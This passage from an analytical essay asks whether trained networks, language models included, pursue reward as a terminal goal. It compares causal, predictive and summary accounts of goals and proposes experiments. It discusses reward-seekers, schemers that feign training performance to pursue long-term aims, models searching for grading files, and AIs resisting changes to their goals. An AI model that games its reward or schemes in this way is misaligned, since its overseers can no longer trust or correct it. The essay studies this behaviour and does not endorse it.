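"Flexible pursuit" in the table means only that behavior follows beliefs about reward. A model could show it by following a learned rule, "do whatever graders are said to prefer", much as the simple switch follows stay-or-switch. The measure also doesn't distinguish terminal from instrumental reward-seeking.

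### Testing for more than sensitivity

A Bayes-adaptive model's behavior should depend on how likely each scoring rule is and how much is at stake, not only on which rule is most likely. The experiments so far compare two opposite beliefs without varying the probability the model assigns to each rule, so a model that weighs probabilities could produce the same results as one that follows whichever rule it assigns the highest probability.

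The promise evaluation could be adapted to tell these models apart. Let $p$ be the probability the model assigns to the grader rewarding completion rather than honesty. Suppose breaking the promise earns 1 from a grader that rewards completion and 0 from one that rewards honesty, while keeping it earns the reverse. A model that maximizes expected reward should break the promise when $p$ is above 0.5.

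Now suppose that a grader that rewards honesty gives −3 for a broken promise instead of 0. Breaking the promise is then worth

$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$$

and keeping it is worth $1-p$, so the threshold rises to 0.8. If $p$ is 0.7, a model that weighs probabilities against rewards breaks its promise in the first version and keeps it in the second. A model that just obeys the likelier grader breaks it in both.

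This test would require copies of a model with different intermediate beliefs, which could be produced with documents stating, for example, that graders reward completion in 70 percent of tasks. The experimenter would then have to check what probability each copy had adopted, perhaps by offering it bets on what a grader will reward. The recall questions that Højmark and colleagues used wouldn't be enough, because they cover which party prefers what, and a model can answer them correctly without being sure that the answers are true. Without such a check, the early checkpoint's 40 percent could mean that the model was unsure what the grader wanted, or that it was sure but gave it little weight.

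Another test could measure whether the model gathers information when doing so gains more reward than it gives up. In coding tasks that let models run commands, both o3 checkpoints searched for grading files in roughly a quarter to a third of samples, and the late checkpoint did so more often. But they gave up little by searching. An experimenter could instead give a model several tasks with the same unknown grader and let it read the scoring rule only by giving up one of them. As with the inspection in the blank room, a model that seeks information to increase its reward should then read the rule only when enough tasks remain, while a model with a habit of searching for graders would read it every time.

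These tests also depend on the model not noticing that someone has edited its beliefs. Højmark and colleagues scanned about 80,000 samples for signs of suspicion, checked the flagged cases by hand, and found one in which a model wrote that the information about graders might be a red herring. The scan could find only doubts that a model wrote down. The researchers are also unsure whether the method will keep working on more capable models.

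## Deciding whether the pattern counts as a terminal goal

Even if a model passed both tests, people could still disagree about what it wants. Some would say it wants reward. Others would say it wants something different in each task, uses reward to get something else, or wants nothing at all. Experiments can settle part of this disagreement, but the rest depends on what people mean by a goal.

### One goal or many

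Someone who drives on the left in London and on the right in Paris may have one constant aim, to drive on whichever side the law requires. Or they may have grown fond of the left in London and then, after a week in Paris, of the right. Philosophers call the first aim *de dicto* (Latin for "about what is said") because its object is whatever fits a description, in this case "the legal side". A fondness for the left is *de re* ("about the thing") because its object is the left side itself, whether or not it is legal.

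Moral philosophers need these terms because people describe two very different desires as desires to do what's right (*Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right*). Michael Smith argued in 1994 that some theories of moral motivation imply that a good person has a standing de dicto desire to "do whatever is right". He thought this was a distortion because a good person cares directly about things like a friend's welfare. Bosco (2025) doubts that Smith's argument defeats those theories.

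Whether or not good people are motivated by a de dicto desire to do what is right, such a desire gives someone who doesn't know what is right a reason to find out. The lever agent starts out in a similar position. If it wants to pull whichever lever produces reward, it has a reason to explore from the start, which it would lack if it came to want red pulls or blue pulls only after seeing one of them rewarded. This slightly favors the de dicto reading, although a habit could also produce the first pull.

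The two readings differ more when the agent can choose its next environment. Suppose it has just spent ten pulls in a red room and can now go through one of three doors, with ten more pulls behind each. It knows the following:

- Door A leads to a red room with the usual payoffs, so the best return is 10.
- Door B leads to a blue room where the blue lever pays 2, so the best return is 20.
- Door C leads to a room that is equally likely to be red or blue, where the paying lever pays 3. Exploring there earns an expected 1.5 + 27 = 28.5.

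| What the agent wants | Its choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| As much reward as possible, whatever earns it (de dicto) | C | 28.5 is the highest expected return |
| To pull whichever lever the room rewards most, wherever it is (de dicto) | A or B | it can pull the correct lever every time, but behind C it may waste a pull |
| Red pulls, which it came to want in the last room (de re) | A | behind B, it would end up pulling blue |
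| Red pulls in one room and blue in the next, with each want ending at the door (de re) | no preference | nothing it wants now depends on the next room |

"It pursues whatever the current environment rewards" fits both de dicto goals in the table, although agents with those goals would choose different doors. A law-abiding person obeys the law wherever they live, but needn't want to move to wherever obeying it is best rewarded. The agent that wants red pulls avoids door B because it expects to want something else afterwards, and Everitt and colleagues' TI-considering agent avoids the user for the same reason.

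The objective $J$ doesn't determine which door to take, because it averages over environments the agent doesn't choose. If a designer adds the doors to the agent's actions, maximizing return favors C. But a network that trained only inside rooms never encountered this larger problem. Its choice of door would also depend on how it compares payoffs between rooms, and the rescaling proof shows that we can't infer this from its pulls inside them.

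### Three accounts of having a goal

On a *causal* account, a goal is an internal state that causes behavior. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend this kind of view for human beliefs and desires, which they consider as real as electrons. They argue that a theory can be about more than its evidence, against opponents who hold that economic theories are only about choices because choices are the only evidence. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, even if pulls were the only evidence about the lever agent, "it wants payoffs" could still be a claim about what produces the pulls.

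Dietrich and List add that a science's evidence grows as its instruments improve. This is especially relevant to networks, because researchers can read and edit their activations. But Dietrich and List don't reduce mental states to brain processes. By analogy, a network's goal needn't correspond to any particular weight, and two networks with very different weights could have the same goal.

On the causal account, a program that stores the payoffs $R_\theta$, keeps a posterior and computes expected returns has the goal of earning payoffs. The simple switch doesn't have this goal, because nothing in it represents what a pull is worth. We won't know whether a trained network has it until someone finds such a representation in the network and shows that the pulls depend on that representation.

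Saying what counts as "such a representation" is harder. Dietrich and List identify a desire by the role it plays in producing action. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* objects that hypotheses of this sort reduce to claims about inputs and outputs, unless one accepts unwelcome restrictions on what counts as a cognitive variable. The switch shows the problem, because someone could call its current setting a belief that red pays and its wiring a desire for payoffs, and in ordinary rooms both would play the right roles. One possible restriction is that an experimenter must be able to change either the belief or the desire and have the agent combine it sensibly with the other. The program meets this restriction, since it will stop exploring if someone changes its stored payoff for grey to 0.96, but the switch doesn't, since it has no stored payoff to change.

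On a *predictive* account, a system has whatever goal best predicts its behavior across many situations. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the method behind this account the intentional stance. An observer attributes beliefs and desires to a system and predicts that it will act rationally given them. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts any system whose performance this method predicts as an intentional system, "whatever its innards", so applying the account doesn't require inspecting the network's internals.

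If ordinary rooms were the only situations, the switch would count as wanting payoffs. But when the display is blank, a description of the switch's wiring predicts its pulls better than "it wants payoffs" does. A trained network could fall anywhere between the switch and the program, depending on how many unfamiliar rooms the goal description predicts correctly. On this account, if two descriptions predict equally well in every possible room, there is no further fact about which goal the network has. In practice, a description usually needs to reflect what causes the behavior in order to predict it in unfamiliar rooms, so someone who starts from predictions will often end up looking inside the network anyway.

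On a *summary* account, utility only summarizes choices. Saying that an agent prefers A to B means only that it chooses A over B, or would if it had the choice. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends this reading, which is common in economics. Its advantage is that it applies to any consistent chooser, whatever its psychology, and researchers have used the theory on rats and pigeons. On this account, the program and the switch both maximize $J$ in ordinary rooms, and that is all there is to say about what they pursue there. The account can still distinguish payoffs from readings, because the choices an agent would make include whether to pull the black lever.

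Thoma also points out that preferences in decision theory are much more specific than the desires we cite in ordinary explanations. We say that someone drank from a mug because they wanted coffee, but the preference might be for drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when one isn't late and there is enough left for one's flatmate. An observer has to infer the simple desire from a pattern of such preferences. The function $U(h)$ is similarly specific because it gives a value to every complete history of ten pulls. "It wants whatever the room rewards" is a simple desire that someone infers from $U$, and different people could infer different ones.

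We may not need one account for every purpose. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that utilities are better treated as psychologically real when describing what agents do, but that we need to treat them as representations of preference to say what agents ought to do. The mathematics of Bayes-adaptive agents mostly concerns what agents ought to do, because it identifies the best policy for a given prior and set of reward functions. The question of what a trained network is pursuing is descriptive.

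### From optimal behavior to a goal

The case for a constant goal can be set out in five premises.

1. Training on many environments favors policies that maximize $J$.
2. This network has learned such a policy.
3. $J$ is the same function in every environment.
4. Maximizing $J$ amounts to doing whatever the current environment rewards.
5. A system whose behavior is optimal under an objective has that objective.

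If all five are true, the network has one constant goal, which is to do whatever its current environment rewards.

Ortega and colleagues' argument supports the premise that training favors such policies. Mikulik and colleagues' bandit networks learned something very close to one, but it is a guess that a language model has learned one.

We can write any list of goals as one function, so the fact that $J$ never changes doesn't show that the agent has only one goal. For example, "pull red in red rooms and blue in blue rooms" is a single instruction that covers two goals. To find out whether an agent has one goal or a list, an experimenter has to test it in a room that isn't on the list. Suppose a new room has a yellow lever, which never appeared in training, and the agent understands that yellow gives the most reward there. An agent that wants whichever lever gives the most reward will pull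 yellow, while an agent that has only learned to want red in some rooms and blue in others has no reason to.

The optimal agent does as well as it can by the true reward function, given what it knows. As the blank room showed, its behavior isn't always what the room rewards most, so the premise that maximizing $J$ amounts to doing whatever the environment rewards is slightly inaccurate.

The weakest premise is that a system has every objective under which its behavior is optimal. In ordinary rooms, stay-or-switch is optimal under every rival goal described earlier, from maximizing readings to leaving the building, so the premise implies that one network has all of these goals at once.

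Whether the premise is true depends on the account of goals. On the summary account, it is true almost by definition, but then the conclusion means only that the network's choices in those rooms fit $J$. On the predictive account, it is true only if the network also behaves as we would predict from the objective in rooms outside training. On the causal account, optimal behavior is evidence of a goal but doesn't establish one. The argument seems convincing when someone accepts the premise in the summary sense and then reads "goal" in the conclusion in the causal sense.

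### Reward as a cause of goals

Turner's argument against treating reward as a network's goal also targets this last premise. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. The definition is about behavior, so the agent doesn't need to represent reward explicitly. "Reward" here means the signal used in training. If we treat the payoffs as the lever agent's task, an agent that pulls the black lever for its readings is a reward optimizer and one that refuses is not. We can't apply the definition in ordinary rooms, because readings and payoffs are always equal there.

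Turner's main example is a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If thoughts about the button played no part, the press doesn't strengthen them. Later, the AI works out what the button does and considers pressing it. Doing so would only make the AI more likely to press the button again. An AI that has come to care about trash has no reason to want that and some reason to avoid it, since it would then put away less trash.

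Turner argues that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that pursue it. Evolution, for example, selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly care about other things. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with reward. Brown and Young's maze agents, which were left with preferences for crosses and for red, are a small demonstration of this.

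The evolution example refutes the general rule, but it doesn't show how often reward becomes the goal. Turner agrees that this can happen, and expects capable agents to care about reward to some extent, but less than about other things.

In response to Turner, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that when a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to lead to reward tends to work better than trying to complete the task, so training should favor choosing actions this way over time. Steve Byrnes described how this could fail. If reward and task completion coincide in the early examples, the agent may adopt completion as its goal, and once it understands its situation, it may avoid the experiences that would change that goal.

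In his reply to Byrnes, Lukas Finnveden points out that much of the disagreement depends on how often reward and the task diverge. Byrnes's story is plausible if they diverge only in rare, drastic cases, such as an AI seizing control of its reward, but less plausible if they differ slightly almost everywhere. When people rate a model's answers, for example, the model can nearly always get slightly higher ratings by considering what the rater will like. The agent can't avoid such cases, because they make up most of its training.

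### When the network itself learns from reward

In September 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. These methods can train a Bayes-adaptive network, so the restriction alone doesn't exclude the lever agent. The lever agent is different because it also learns from reward within an episode, while its weights stay fixed.

Turner asks people who expect agents to think about reward why an untrained agent would do so any more than it would think about the walls being blue. In the lever room, the answer is that the readings are the only evidence of which lever gives reward. Using them raises the best expected return from 6 to 9.5. Computations that take account of reward help produce that gain, so training will strengthen them by the mechanism Turner describes.

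This is a good reason to expect such a network to track reward, but a much weaker reason to expect it to want the readings for their own sake. Suppose every training room also had a sign naming the lever that gives reward. The network would learn to use the sign and could pull the correct lever without first seeing a 0. It would then get every reward with little use for the readings. So the need to find out which lever gives reward can explain why the network attends to the readings, whatever it wants in the end.

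Language models usually receive no reward signal while they work, so this reply doesn't apply to them directly. Turner mentions another route that does apply, the effect of varied training, which *Physics of RL* later expressed in equations. But Turner adds that the same training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. Turner also hadn't analyzed what changes when a network starts out as a language model, which may already encode a lot of information about graders before reinforcement learning begins.

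### Wanting reward for itself or for something else

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) puts the rival predictions into one framework. It treats an AI's behavior as the product of "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence when training strengthens it because of the behavior it causes. A motivation is a pattern that favors actions predicted to bring about some result. The post uses motivations only to model how inputs lead to outputs and does not claim that the AI contains a mechanism resembling one, so it relies on the predictive account.

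In a simple version of the model, three kinds of motivation do equally well in training:

- *Reward-seekers* want reward, or something closely tied to it, for its own sake.
- *Schemers* want something that comes later, such as power in the long run. They seek reward because they need to survive training to get it.
- *Kludges* are patchworks of narrower aims and habits that together earn as much reward as possible.

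Reward is a terminal goal for the reward-seeker and an instrumental goal for the schemer, while the kludge may have no general interest in reward. The three lever agents are small examples of these types. The one that wants readings is a reward-seeker, the one that wants to leave the building is a schemer, and the one that follows stay-or-switch is a kludge.

The post compares the model to Bayesian inference, with fitness in training as the evidence and everything else that makes a motivation more or less likely as the prior. If all three kinds would behave identically in training, their behavior there can't change their relative odds. Someone who starts out thinking schemers are half as likely as reward-seekers should still think so after a million perfect episodes.

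The answer therefore depends on the prior, and the considerations in the post conflict. A single general motive may be simpler to represent than a kludge. There are many more possible long-term aims than ways of wanting reward, which favors schemers, though a commenter objected that such counting proves nothing without an account of what networks tend to learn. Schemers also need an extra step of reasoning, from the long-term aim to reward, which may make them less likely. Kludges should do worse in a new environment where the AI knows what would earn reward but has no habit for it. If developers use only a few kinds of reward function, though, a kludge may be enough to do well in training.

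An instrumental goal can also turn into a terminal one. The agent that wants to leave the building needs high readings to do so. In training, the attendant always looks at the readings, so the part of the agent that would stop caring about them once the door was open is never used. That part may be lost, leaving an agent that wants high readings for their own sake. The agent's behavior in training would be the same before and after this change.

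Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that reward-seekers are only one kind of fitness-seeker. A fitness-seeker terminally wants to influence what the AI does once deployed, or wants something that closely leads to this influence, such as reward. The differences between kinds of fitness-seeker are small in training but can matter elsewhere.

| Type | What it wants for its own sake | Its interest in reward |
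|---|---|---|
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | reward in the current episode | terminal |
| Return-on-the-action seeker | reward from the current action onward | terminal, but only for later rewards |
| Influence-seeker | to shape the AI's behavior after training | instrumental |
| Schemer (outside the family) | a further, usually long-term, outcome | instrumental |

In the lever room, the two types that want reward for its own sake make the same pulls, because no pull can change the rewards already received. They would choose differently if, after five successful pulls, the agent could give up its sixth to double the rewards of the first five. An agent that counts the whole episode would accept, since it gains 5 and loses 1, but one that counts only from the current pull onward would refuse, since it counts only the loss.

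Current tests don't separate terminal from instrumental reward-seeking. In the experiments with contrasting beliefs, a model that seeks reward as an end and one that seeks it as a means would both respond to what the grader rewards. Redwood Research discusses another kind of experiment, the "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer an AI control over its own training in an isolated setting, or a high reward for something harmful, and watch whether it accepts. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then decide not to use the AI. An influence-seeker or a schemer should refuse, to avoid being found out.

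Neither accepting nor refusing the offer shows whether the AI's interest in reward is terminal. An AI might accept because reward helps it get something else it wants within the same episode. It might refuse because it has a terminal desire for influence, a longer-term plan, or good values. It may also not believe the offer, and if developers train against the results, it may just learn to distrust such offers.

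A more direct test would separate reward from its consequences. The experimenter would have to convince a model that a score will be recorded but will never affect the model's weights or whether anyone uses the model. A schemer, which pursues the score only as a means to another goal, would stop pursuing it. A model that kept pursuing the score might have it as a terminal goal or might be acting out of habit, so the experimenter would also need to check that the model adapts when the way to earn the score changes. Even then, "reward" may be too vague, since a model that pursues a high number in the log files could ignore a number that only updates its weights, and vice versa.

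It is also unclear what a reward-seeker would do where nobody is giving rewards, since "do whatever is rewarded here" would not specify any action. Redwood Research distinguishes agents that act as if they were in training, however unlikely that is, from agents that weigh their desire for reward by the probability that they are. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is in training. Seeking reward is worth 1 to it, but only if it is in training, while following some other motive is worth 0.1 either way. An agent that assumes it is in training compares 1 with 0.1 and seeks reward. An agent that uses the probability compares 0.01 with 0.1 and follows the other motive. The two agents have the same mixture of goals but behave differently, so an observer might wrongly conclude that only one of them cares about reward.

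All of this concerns the motives that training produces, which an AI could later revise by reflecting on them. Oliver Habryka commented that *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* leaves out reflection, which Habryka expects to be one of the main influences on powerful AIs. The model's author agreed in 2026 that the omission is important and that reflection might even be the dominant cause of AI motivations. Redwood Research gives two reasons to doubt that a desire for reward would survive reflection. An AI with long-term goals has more reason to preserve them than an AI whose goal ends with the episode. The concept of reward also fits poorly in many situations that a powerful AI might consider, including one where it fully controls its own reward. These are conjectures, but they mean that evidence of a terminal goal now may not be evidence that the goal will last.

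### Which evidence counts

Someone who wants to show that a network has the terminal goal of doing whatever its environment rewards needs different evidence on each account.

| Account | Evidence that would satisfy it | Does the switch have the goal? | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | a representation of what each lever is worth, separate from beliefs about θ; edits to it change choices as predicted, including in new rooms; the pursuit continues when reward no longer leads to anything else | no | Turner, on what reward strengthens; critics who say that optimal behavior isn't enough |
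| Predictive | one description of the goal, fixed in advance, that beats its rivals in rooms outside training, including the black lever, the yellow lever, the three doors and the score that leads to nothing | only if ordinary rooms are the whole test | the behavioral selection model; Redwood Research; Turner's definition of a reward optimizer |
| Summary | consistent choices that fit $J$ over the whole range of choices in question | yes, in ordinary rooms | the optimality proofs; defenders of a constant goal, when they infer it from optimal behavior alone |
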